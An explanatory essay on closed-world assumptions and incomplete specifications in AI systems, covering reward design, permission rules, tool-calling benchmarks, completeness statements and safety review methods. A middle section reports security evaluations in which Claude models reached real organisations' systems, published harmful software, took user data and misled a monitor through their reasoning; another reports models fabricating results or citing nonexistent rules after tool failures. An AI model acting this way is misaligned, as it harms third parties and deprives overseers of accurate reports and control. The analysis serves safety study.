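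The paper's remedy is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment, so the robot works out which intended rewards would have made that choice likely:

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(s)) / Σ_v exp(β w·φ(v))

Here s is the set of weights the designer stated, and w is a candidate for the intended weights. φ(v) is the average number of times each feature would occur if a robot followed the weights v in the training environment. The sum runs over every set of weights the designer might have stated, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good weights.

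The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count in φ(v) is zero for every v. The intended weight for lava is therefore always multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. If the robot's prior treats the features independently, reading the reward leaves it exactly as uncertain about lava as before. This is correct, because the designer's zero weight for lava carried no information.

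Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, so the shortcut scores 18 and the detour 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. If the weight for lava could be anything from -10 to 10, the shortcut's worst total is 18 - 30 = -12, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had only raw readings for each terrain and no label for lava.

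Such a cautious robot would also take the long way around a new pavement that is safe to cross. It also needs some feature that distinguishes lava from dirt. If its sensors give identical readings for both, it has no separate weight for lava to be uncertain about.

Later work mostly consulted the designer again. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Sören Mindermann and colleagues had the system ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, and it did substantially better than the original method in new environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), Jerry He and Anca Dragan went further by having the system show the designer unusual environments while the reward was still in development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in held-out environments faster.

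In a 2020 paper on robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections, Andreea Bobu and colleagues described a problem that remains when a person cares about something that none of the robot's candidate objectives includes. Methods that track uncertainty then fail as the pump program did, because they only compare the candidates with one another. Bobu's group had the robot measure how well its best candidate explains what the person is doing, and learn less from the person's input when the fit is poor.

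### Permission rules

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its shared documents. The company can list the forbidden actions and allow the rest (default permission), or list the allowed actions and forbid the rest (default denial). Both policies apply the closed-world rule to their list, so an unlisted action counts as not forbidden under default permission and as not allowed under default denial.

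Default permission and default denial differ when the agent tries something nobody foresaw, such as changing who can see a document. Under default permission, the agent can make the payroll file public because no rule forbids it. Default denial prevents this, but it also stops the agent from changing the setting when an employee has a good reason to ask.

In their 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended denying access by default. They argued that the designers of a large system will always fail to think some things through, so the safe default is to refuse. They also pointed out that when a system wrongly refuses access, somebody soon complains, whereas wrongly allowed access may continue unnoticed. This second argument is especially useful for missing categories, because the designer can learn from each complaint which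 case the list left out.

Default denial is only as strict as the entries on the list. If the company allows the agent to "edit documents", and the software counts a sharing setting as part of a document, the agent can publish the payroll file under either rule. An entry such as "run a program" covers almost anything. Narrower entries block more unforeseen actions but also more ordinary work, and people may respond by widening the list or approving every request without reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw this problem, and wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly.

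Real products mix the two rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that lets through any action covered by an explicit permission. Anthropic says a classifier checks every other action and denies any that match a block rule. An action that matches neither kind of rule is therefore permitted by default. The classifier reduces the risk somewhat, because it can recognise a harmful action whose exact form nobody listed.

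### Tool lists

Developers give a language model tools, such as a weather lookup or a database search, by listing each one with a description. Sometimes no tool on the list can do what the user wants. The model should then report this to the user, but many models call a tool anyway, much as the animal classifier had to label the tractor a cat.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests this with 3,652 questions that nobody can answer without a tool. The model has four options: call a tool, ask for missing details, admit that it can't help, or answer directly, which here always means making the answer up. For 1,295 of them, the right choice is to admit that it can't help. For example, a model that can search only student records may get a question about students' grades.

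When a question came with no tools at all, Llama 3.1 70B still chose to call one 57% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 23%. GPT-4o's rate was 26%, but on only 18 questions. These models are old now, but the pattern of errors is still informative. The Qwen models often avoided a wrong call but then answered directly or asked for more details, and they hardly ever chose the option of admitting that they couldn't help.

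The standard test of tool use is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues. Its fourth version has two categories in which no offered tool fits the request (*T-Lens*, 2026). This "irrelevance" test is easier than *When2Call*, because the offered tools often have little to do with the question and the model only has to avoid calling any of them. GPT-4o scored 84% on an earlier version of the irrelevance test and 61% on *When2Call*.

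Recent results on the irrelevance test suggest that training a model to use tools can make it worse at noticing when none fits. In *TOUMAII* (2026), a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, correctly avoided calling a tool 76% of the time. After further training on a new set of tool-calling examples, that rate fell to between 66% and 69%, although the model got better at recognising when a tool did fit.

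*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that a model trained on cases where the necessary tool was absent did not learn to decline when offered a plausible but wrong tool. Its score on one of the two irrelevance categories fell from 74% to 66%. Training on near misses, where a tool looks right but can't do the job, raised the overall score from 75% to 90%, about what it was before any of this training. It also made the model less likely to ask for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

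Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, looked for the cause inside six small open models, which scored between 55% and 70% on *When2Call*. They identified internal features that go with calling a tool and others that go with asking for details, and fitted this formula:

P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(βm + β₀)))

Here m is the average strength of the "call" features minus that of the "ask" features. If only this difference mattered, β₀ would be zero and a model with m = 0 would call half the time. In all six models β₀ was positive, so they leaned towards calling even when m was zero. In five of the six, cancelling this offset raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points on questions where the model should not have made a call. However, the researchers left out responses in which a model said it couldn't help, so their analysis applies more directly to missing details than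 to missing tools.

Larger models have trouble too, at least on a broader test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back from the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. These scores cover eight kinds of problem, and missing tools are only one of them. The models that were best at completing tasks were not reliably the best at holding back.

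A listed tool can also fail when the agent calls it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. With a typical system prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest: the model either made up a value or declined by citing a rule or limitation that did not exist. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they checked includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. When they added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest responses fell to 0.9%. This is unusually direct evidence that the lack of a category for failed calls was causing most of the dishonest responses.

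Evaluators also have to decide what an agent should do when a required tool is missing. *UniACE* (2026) gives instructions for judging a part of the Berkeley test that covers this case. An agent passes if it reports the limitation, declines with an explanation, completes what it can, or finds a valid workaround with its other tools. It fails if it pretends the tool exists or uses an unrelated one. Most of these are easy to judge, but whether a workaround is valid depends on what the agent is allowed to access or change, which a tool list doesn't determine.

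### Claims about the situation

A specification often describes the agent's surroundings, and this description can close the world more thoroughly than any list. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It reported three on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the fourth in a longer assessment in September.

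The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its situation |
|---|---|---|
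| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Called the internet a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Recognised the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
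| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's information | Treated the system as part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to take the real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had changed its mind and found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could cause harm. It also accepted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

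The evidence for this judgement is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1%. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment just as often, in about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

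The incidents may also reflect a gap in the specification, though this interpretation goes beyond Anthropic's judgement of the models. The specification described a simulated world with no way out, and had no category or instruction for real systems that a model reached by mistake. If everything within reach is part of the exercise, then a newly discovered company must be too. This is the same inference as domain closure in a database.

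Several of Anthropic's experiments support this reading, because they supplied what the prompts had left out:

- When Opus 4.7 received further evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the company's system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% originally. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already knew the company was real, and what it lacked was a statement that the company was off limits.
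- The internal research model's assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. When the researchers gave it a command for ending a task that had become impossible, with no penalty, it gave up within four turns of finding the target gone in every replay.
- The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command, but the command didn't work. The model tried to give up, failed, and tried seven more times during the run.

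Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Its later tests make this less certain. A reminder of the scope made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 still did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

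These exercises really were simulations, and the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages may overstate the risk. But the exercises still show that models given the same kind of task can behave very differently, and that stating the scope does not guarantee that a model will stay within it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. Unlike the library program, which had no term for theft, Mythos 5 had the relevant category but argued itself out of applying it.

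An agent can go beyond its intended scope even without a false claim about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs during separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where internet access was deliberate.

The description of the situation also misled the software meant to catch such behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the transcripts, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the low figure may be because the classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity and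 this run looked like an ordinary exercise, in which case an exception written for simulated attacks would have covered a real one.

Anthropic's tests before release had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one.

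## Stating which lists are complete

A designer can prevent some of these errors by stating whether each list a system relies on is complete. In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, Motro (1986) objected that the closed-world assumption treats a whole database as complete, when usually only parts of it are. Motro proposed storing completeness statements with the data, so that the system can apply the closed-world rule only to the complete parts.

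For an AI system, this becomes a procedure with four steps:

1. Write down every list the system relies on. Database tables are only a start, because output labels, terrain types, permissions, tools and the systems that belong to a security exercise are lists too.
2. Mark each list as complete, partial or unknown. A partial list has known gaps, while "unknown" means that nobody has checked.
3. Record which cases the mark covers and when someone last confirmed it.
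4. Work out what follows if an entry is missing. Where the list is complete, the answer is "no". Everywhere else it is "unknown", and the agent has to look further, ask or hold back.

The table applies these steps to the agent that decides whether Service F may go into production, with invented details.

| List | Mark | Scope and date | What a missing entry means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment approvals | Complete | All services, 9:00 today | No approval, so deny |
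| Incident notes | Partial | Complete for the platform team's services, yesterday evening | For those services, no incident up to yesterday evening; for others, unknown |
| Services that depend on Service F | Unknown | Nobody has checked | Unknown, so look further or ask |
| Kinds of fact that affect a release | Unknown | Five relations in the glossary | The agent has no term for it |

### The UNIX softbot

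*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes an early software robot, or "softbot", that pursued its goals by running UNIX commands and using internet services, much as coding agents do now. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for the softbot that treats an unlisted fact as unknown unless the planner has evidence that the list is complete.

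That evidence often comes from the command itself. For example, "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If the softbot runs it on the directory /tex and sees only paper.tex and proofs.tex, it can conclude that /tex contains no file called foo. (Plain "ls" would not justify this, because it leaves out hidden files.) The softbot could never store all the names that are not in /tex, so it stores a single statement that its record of the files there is complete. To find out whether something is true, it then goes through three cases:

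- If the fact is in its record, the softbot uses the recorded answer, which may be true or false.
- If the fact is not in the record but a completeness statement covers it, the fact is false.
- Otherwise the fact is unknown, and the softbot can run a command to find out.

These three cases apply the local closed-world assumption. Golden and colleagues would object to calling it an assumption here, because the softbot has run a command that returns a complete list.

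The softbot's own actions can make a completeness statement false. Suppose it has recorded the length of every file in /papers. If it compresses one of them, that file's new length is unknown, so the record of lengths is incomplete, although the record of which files exist is still complete. Moving a new file into the directory can also make the record of lengths incomplete until the softbot measures that file. Moving a file out leaves the record complete, because it still covers all the files that remain. The planner tracks these effects and either avoids an action that would make a statement it still needs false or makes the statement true again afterwards.

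Other people's actions are harder to track. The planner assumes that nobody else changes the files while it works, which is often false on a shared computer. The softbot therefore gave its beliefs, including its completeness statements, an expiry time. This is why step 3 records a date.

An agent can also use completeness statements to decide when to stop searching. Suppose the softbot is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80, and the airline offers none. If the softbot knows that the airline lists all its own flights, it can give up. Otherwise, it has to try every travel agency it can find, and may contact the same agency several times because several directories list it.

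Golden and colleagues measured this effect on 22 file-handling problems, nine of which had no solution. With completeness statements, the softbot considered 420 plans and executed 55 steps in total. Without them, it considered 3,707 plans and executed 724 steps, and still ran out of time on eight problems. The problems were simple searches and file moves on one operating system, but the results show that an agent can waste most of its effort looking for things that are not there if it treats everything unlisted as unknown.

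### What a completeness statement implies

A user's question rarely matches a completeness statement exactly, so the system has to work out whether the statements cover it. Motro gives the example of a database of music recordings that is complete for the CBS label and for French composers. The first statement covers a search for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth, so if the search finds nothing, the system can tell the user with authority that there is no such recording. The second covers a search for recordings of nineteenth-century French composers' works.

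A database may be complete for only part of what a user asks. If it is complete for French and German composers and a user asks for all recordings of operas, the answer may lack operas by Italian composers. Motro's system can still report that the answer is complete for operas by French and German composers, which is more useful than the list alone or a general warning that something may be missing.

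Checking whether one description covers another can require theorem proving, which is slow and in general may never finish. Motro avoided this by storing simple completeness statements as extra rows in the table. For example, a row with "CBS" under the label and a star in other columns means that the table has every CBS recording. Ordinary query operations carry these rows along with the data, so the answer includes its own completeness statements. However, some statements are too complicated to write this way.

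Levy's (1999) patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, describes another test, in which an answer is complete if inserting the rows that may be missing could not change it. Suppose a company's list of employees is complete, but its list of the safety courses they have passed is complete only from 2020 onwards. The answer to "who passed a course in 2024?" is complete, because any missing row dates from before 2020. But "who has never passed a course?" fails the test, because the answer may include an employee who passed one in 2015, and inserting the missing row would remove that person.

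Missing rows usually make an answer too short, but the second query uses negation, so they make its answer too long, and some of the names in it may be wrong. An agent that used the answer to decide who needs training would waste some people's time. If it asked "who has passed every course?" and the list of courses was missing one, it might send an untrained person to do dangerous work.

*Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* treats the approaches of Motro, Levy and the softbot's designers as different ways of formalising the same local assumption.

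### Certain answers

Database theory has a more general way to define what an incomplete record supports. A completion is a complete database that the incomplete one could stand for. The certain answers to a query are the answers that appear in every completion:

certain(Q, D) = ⋂ { Q(D′) : D′ is a completion of D }

Here D is the incomplete database, Q is the query, and Q(D′) is the set of answers Q returns on the completion D′. The intersection ⋂ keeps only the answers common to all these sets.

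Suppose a company's record lists Ann as working in Vancouver and Bob as working in either Vancouver or Toulouse. Bob works in Vancouver in some completions and in Toulouse in others, so Ann is the only certain answer to "who works in Vancouver?" Both Ann and Bob are certain answers to "who works in Vancouver or Toulouse?" Certain answers can handle the kind of "or" that breaks Reiter's rule.

A completeness statement rules out some of the completions. Suppose the company declares its list of Vancouver staff complete. The list has only Ann, so Bob cannot be in Vancouver and must be in Toulouse, which is now a certain answer even though no row contains it. If the declaration is wrong and Bob does work in Vancouver, the system will return a false answer as certain, which can do more damage than having no completeness statement.

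Without completeness statements, few negative answers are certain. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of searching for winners of the Nobel Peace Prize who are not US citizens. Under the open-world assumption, the search returns nobody, because any winner might hold a US citizenship that the record omits.

Libkin's *How to Define Certain Answers* calls this definition universally accepted and then questions it. The definition leaves out answers that are merely possible, which limits its practical use. If the Vancouver office is on fire and an agent needs a list of people who may be inside, it should include every name that appears in at least one completion, so Bob belongs on the list. The cautious set of answers depends on what the agent will do with them.

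### Writing statements that are true

A completeness statement compares the record with reality, so it needs a clear rule for what belongs on the list. Razniewski and colleagues call a record complete for a given selection, such as "awards won by Marie Curie", if the selection returns the same entries from the record as it would from an ideal record of the truth. This works for places of birth or members of the United Nations, but not for hobbies, because nobody can settle whether Einstein's included walking or eating chocolate. A list of "everything that could go wrong on this job" has the same problem, so a designer should doubt any claim that it is complete.

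A false claim that a list is complete can become true if its scope is narrowed. A table of composers will never include everyone who ever wrote music, since many were known only to a few people. But Motro points out that the same table may be complete if it is meant to list the composers whose works the Los Angeles Philharmonic will perform this season. Similarly, a robot's list of objects may be incomplete for kitchens in general but complete for a sealed test kitchen that its engineers stocked themselves.

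A reviewer can use a count to check whether a list is complete. If a source says that Curie received 37 awards and the record has two, the record contains about 5.4% of them. If the numbers match and every entry is correct, the record is complete. The count can come from text that does not list the items, so a reviewer can discover that entries are missing without knowing what they are.

Some systems use a general rule to infer from the data which lists are complete. The partial completeness assumption, for example, treats a subject's list as complete once it has at least one entry. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice, and it is safe for places of birth, since everyone has exactly one. But it fails for Curie's citizenship, because her record lists only Poland and the rule would imply that she was never a citizen of France or Russia. A designer who adopts such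 a rule is making another closed-world assumption and should add it to the inventory.

Some lists also stay complete longer than others. A list of Einstein's publications that was complete in 2018 is probably still complete, but a list of books about him probably isn't, because people keep writing them. Razniewski and colleagues therefore describe completeness statements with an end date, such as "complete until 2023". They recommend collecting these statements while people enter the data, for example with a checkbox that an author ticks after finishing a topic. The author usually knows then whether anything is missing, whereas a reviewer years later has to reconstruct it.

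Language models can suggest completeness statements too. In one of the survey's examples, ChatGPT correctly confirmed that a record of Barack Obama's children was complete and rejected the idea that Einstein had published only 75 articles. But Razniewski and colleagues warn that models make things up, especially about obscure topics, and that a statement without a source is hard to use. If a model suggests that a list is complete, that is a good reason to check the list before marking it as complete.

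### Giving unlisted facts a probability

Marking a fact as "unknown" is sometimes too vague to act on, and a range of probabilities is more precise. An ordinary probabilistic database gives each listed fact a probability and every unlisted fact a probability of zero. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) proposes allowing an unlisted fact to have any probability from zero to a cap, λ, so the answer to a query is also a range.

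Suppose an agent wants to restart a server, and this would be harmful if any of three customers has a job running on it. The record lists no such jobs. If the three possible jobs are independent and the cap is 0.05, the chance that at least one is running is lowest when each has a probability of zero and highest when each has a probability of 0.05:

lowest = 1 - (1 - 0)³ = 0

highest = 1 - (1 - 0.05)³ = 1 - 0.857 = 0.143

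A closed database would return 0, but under the stated cap the true chance could be as high as one in seven. If the jobs might not be independent, the maximum rises slightly, to 0.15. An agent that accepts a risk of at most 1% would have to check before restarting the server. If it learns that the record is complete for two of the three customers, only one job remains open, and the upper limit falls to 0.05.

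This approach avoids the zero-prior problem in the pump program. An unlisted fact can have a probability above zero, so later evidence can raise that probability. Ceylan and colleagues note that systems that build databases from web text already behave this way, since they keep adding facts that had zero probability under their own mathematics.

These systems also provide a natural cap, because they discard facts whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. They do this partly because they could not store every fact. Ceylan and colleagues calculate that storing a probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would take 196 exabytes. If a system discards everything below 0.3, then 0.3 is a reasonable cap for the facts it left out. An agent's designer usually has no such threshold and must choose the cap by judgement.

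The choice of cap greatly affects the range. Ceylan and colleagues queried part of the NELL database to check whether the film *Trainspotting* had an actor who had not directed a film. It did, but the closed database gave this a probability of zero. The upper limit on the probability rose from 0.78 with a cap of 0.3 to 0.98 with a cap of 0.7. The number of unlisted facts matters too. With 100 possible jobs instead of three and the same cap of 0.05, the range runs from 0 to 0.994, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. Ceylan and colleagues see narrowing these ranges as a key challenge, and suggest adding constraints such as a limit on the average probability of unlisted facts.

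For standard database queries without negation, finding the range is about as hard as finding the single answer in a closed database, which is quick for some queries and very slow for others. The system finds the lower limit by setting the probability of every unlisted fact to zero, and the upper limit by setting it to the cap. It can treat many of these facts as a group. With negation, raising a fact's probability may make one part of a query more likely and another less likely, so the system may have to search through combinations. Some queries that are quick to answer in a closed database then become NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known for them.

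The method also assumes a fixed, finite list of objects. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2018) extends it to infinitely many objects. The extension allows for a fourth customer whom nobody has recorded, but not for a new kind of event that could make a restart harmful.

### Whether language models follow the statements

A model may not apply the completeness statements in its prompt, even when they are accurate. *ClosureBench* tests whether models do so. Its full set contains 320 scenarios from eight areas, including hospital access, procurement and robot operations. Each scenario has three versions, making 960 questions. The versions share the same facts and rules but differ in their instructions, which are to treat all unlisted facts as unknown, to treat them all as false, or to treat them as false only for the relations the prompt names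 as complete. The model answers "true", "false" or "unknown".

In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the facts settle the answer whichever rule applies. In the other 192, the answer depends on the rule. The scores of 18% to 99% mentioned earlier cover only these 192, and they count a scenario as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. The same six models score 51% to 99.6% when all 320 scenarios are marked this way, and 71% to 99.9% when the 960 questions are marked individually.

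Belardinelli and colleagues also built versions that require an action or use two sources. The table shows averages over three runs. The second column covers the 192 scenarios, and the last four columns show how often each model made an error in cases where an error was possible.

| Model | Overall accuracy | All three right | Left a complete list open | Asked when it should deny | Closed an open source | Left a complete source open |
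|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 43% | 23% | 0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 38% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 21% | 30% | 5% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 68% | 39% | 8% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 95% | 46% | 3% | 71% |

The models made the most errors under the local rule. Mistral Medium and both DeepSeek models always answered "unknown" correctly when the relation was open, but they still answered "unknown" in 38% to 50% of cases when the prompt named the relation as complete. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, which suggests that the questions are clear.

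The same error affects decisions. In the action version, most models often asked for more information even when a complete record already showed that they should deny the request. This is safer than approving it, but the needless questions slow down work.

In the two-source version, one source is complete for certain relations and the other is partial. A model can wrongly treat the partial source as complete and deny a service whose approval is missing from it, or it can treat the complete source as partial and keep looking. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the first error 30% of the time, although it had never treated an open relation as closed in the main test. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that errs toward "unknown" in one format will do so in another.

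Treating a partial source as complete can be more dangerous than these results suggest. The rules in *ClosureBench* contain no negation, so treating a missing fact as false can lead to a wrong denial but never to a wrong approval. Many real rules contain negation, such as "deploy if there is no open incident". Under that rule, an agent that treated a partial list of incidents as complete would wrongly approve a release if the only open incident was missing from the list.

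Completeness can also change while an agent is working. In a further test of 100 conversations, the prompt first declared every relation open, then every relation complete, then only some of them complete. The models handled the change from open to complete almost perfectly. In half the conversations, the relation in question was still declared complete after the last change, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases, Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%. These models seem to have reacted to the list of complete relations getting shorter, regardless of whether the relation was still on it.

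Results also depended somewhat on the sampling temperature. The main tests used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. At a higher temperature, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for getting all three versions right fell from 77% to 61%, while its overall accuracy fell by three points.

*ClosureBench* generates its scenarios from templates, so the wording varies little. The models never run a real tool, and the benchmark specifies exactly which relations are complete, which a deployed agent's prompt may not do. None of the six models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose strongest models may do better. The results are good evidence that a clear completeness statement is not always enough, but they don't measure how often deployed agents make these mistakes.

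A designer could avoid this problem by having code make the decision instead of the language model. In *ClosureBench*, a short program produces the correct answers by working through nearly the same cases as the softbot. Similar code could check the completeness statements whenever an agent looks something up, so that the tool returns "no" or "unknown" instead of an empty result. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test this combination, and it still depends on someone having marked the lists correctly.

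### Completeness of the vocabulary

All these methods deal with missing facts about relations the system already has. In the fully closed version of the Service F scenario, the prompt declares all predicates (relations) in the vocabulary complete, meaning that the record contains every approval, every test result and so on for the five relations in the glossary. Relations outside the glossary may still matter.

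The security team's freeze on releases, for example, fits none of the five relations. If Service F has passed its tests and has approval, the agent will approve its release despite the freeze, even if every completeness statement is true. Certain answers do not help, because the completions differ only in facts about those five relations. Capping the probability of unlisted facts does not help either, because the system cannot express a fact about a freeze and so cannot give it a probability.

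Comparing entries with one another has the same limit. It can show that Einstein's entry lacks something other physicists' entries have. But as Razniewski and colleagues point out, if the relation "known for" is absent from the whole database, comparing entries won't show that Einstein's lacks it.

This is why the inventory for Service F has a row for the kinds of fact that affect a release. That row should usually be marked "unknown", but the mark alone gives an agent nothing to look up. Someone who understands releases has to ask what could make a release unsafe but can't be recorded in any of the five relations.

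## Reviewing a specification for missing cases

Specification review means examining a specification for missing cases before the system runs. A compiler can do some of this work in seconds. Automatic methods like this are thorough, but they can only check the specification against a list that somebody has already written. Finding a category missing from that list, such as the release freeze, depends on someone asking the right question, which is slower and less certain.

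### Completeness checks

Some compilers reject a program that leaves a case out. In Rust, for example, a programmer can define three statuses for a release: tested, approved and withdrawn. If a list of cases covers only the first two, the compiler rejects the program and reports that the third is missing. If the programmer later adds the status "frozen", the compiler flags every such list that doesn't cover it.

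Requirements engineers can apply the same idea before anyone writes code. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), describe a tool that checks requirements written as tables. One of their examples is a simplified safety system for a nuclear reactor, which injects coolant into the core when the water pressure is too low. An operator can override the injection, so the outcome depends on two variables:

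| Pressure | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | Always | Never |
| Too low | Overridden | Not overridden |

Each row has to pass two tests. If c₁, …, c_p are the conditions in the row, then

Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ c_p = true

Disjointness: c_i ∧ c_j = false for every pair of different conditions

The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Coverage ensures that every case has at least one outcome, and disjointness ensures that no case has more than one. In the bottom row, "overridden or not overridden" is always true, and "overridden and not overridden" is always false. The top row also passes both checks, so each of the six combinations of pressure and override has exactly one outcome.

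Suppose the author had typed "overridden" in both cells of the bottom row. "Overridden or overridden" is false when nobody has overridden the injection, so that case has no outcome. When somebody has overridden it, the table gives two outcomes. The tool reports both errors and shows a case that produces each.

Now suppose that the coolant tank can be empty, which the table doesn't mention. If the pressure is too low and nobody has overridden the injection, the table turns it on and the pump runs dry. The table still passes both tests. Adding the tank to the list of variables doesn't change this, because "not overridden" covers a full tank and an empty one alike. The check becomes useful only when somebody writes the tank into a condition. If the condition for "on" becomes "not overridden and tank full", the coverage test gives

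overridden ∨ (not overridden ∧ tank full) = overridden ∨ tank full

This is false when the tank is empty and nobody has overridden the injection, so the tool would report that case as missing. The check covers only what the specification already contains, so a person has to think of a new variable before the tool can work out its consequences.

Within that limit, the check works very well. Heitmeyer and her colleagues ran the tool on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft. Two teams had already reviewed the document carefully, one of computer scientists and the other of engineers who maintained the software. The tool checked 36 tables with 98 rows and reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them missing cases. Nine left out the third value of the same variable. Another three came from a revision that added a fourth steering phase without updating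 every table.

Heitmeyer and colleagues convincingly explain why the reviewers missed the missing cases. A careful reader can spot a conflict between two overlapping conditions because both are visible in the table. But to notice a missing case, the reader has to know every value a variable can take, and the document gave this information elsewhere or not at all.

The full analysis, which also looked for overlaps in some much larger tables, took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation. By contrast, *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of manually inspecting the tables for the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant at millions of dollars. Most of the work for the automatic check comes earlier, when someone has to write the requirements as tables and declare the possible values of each variable. Those declarations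 are also closed lists, so if the A-7 document had declared only three steering phases, the three outdated tables would have passed the check.

### STPA

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a system, but a reviewer can work through a fixed set of questions about each thing the system does. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of this kind from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook*, written by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas in 2018, explains it with the automatic brakes of an aircraft:

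1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft slows down during take-off after it has passed the speed at which it can still stop safely.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. The crew arms the brake controller, the controller commands the wheel brakes, and sensors report the wheel speeds and whether there is weight on the wheels.
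3. For each command, ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe. The *Handbook* gives four ways in which this can happen.
4. For each unsafe command, ask what could cause it.

The table follows the brake command through step 3 and adds invented answers for the agent that approves releases.

| How the command can be unsafe | Brake | Approve a release |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system | The agent holds back an urgent security fix |
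| Given | Braking during a normal take-off | The agent approves a release during a freeze |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | The agent approves before the last test has finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Not applicable, because an approval has no duration |

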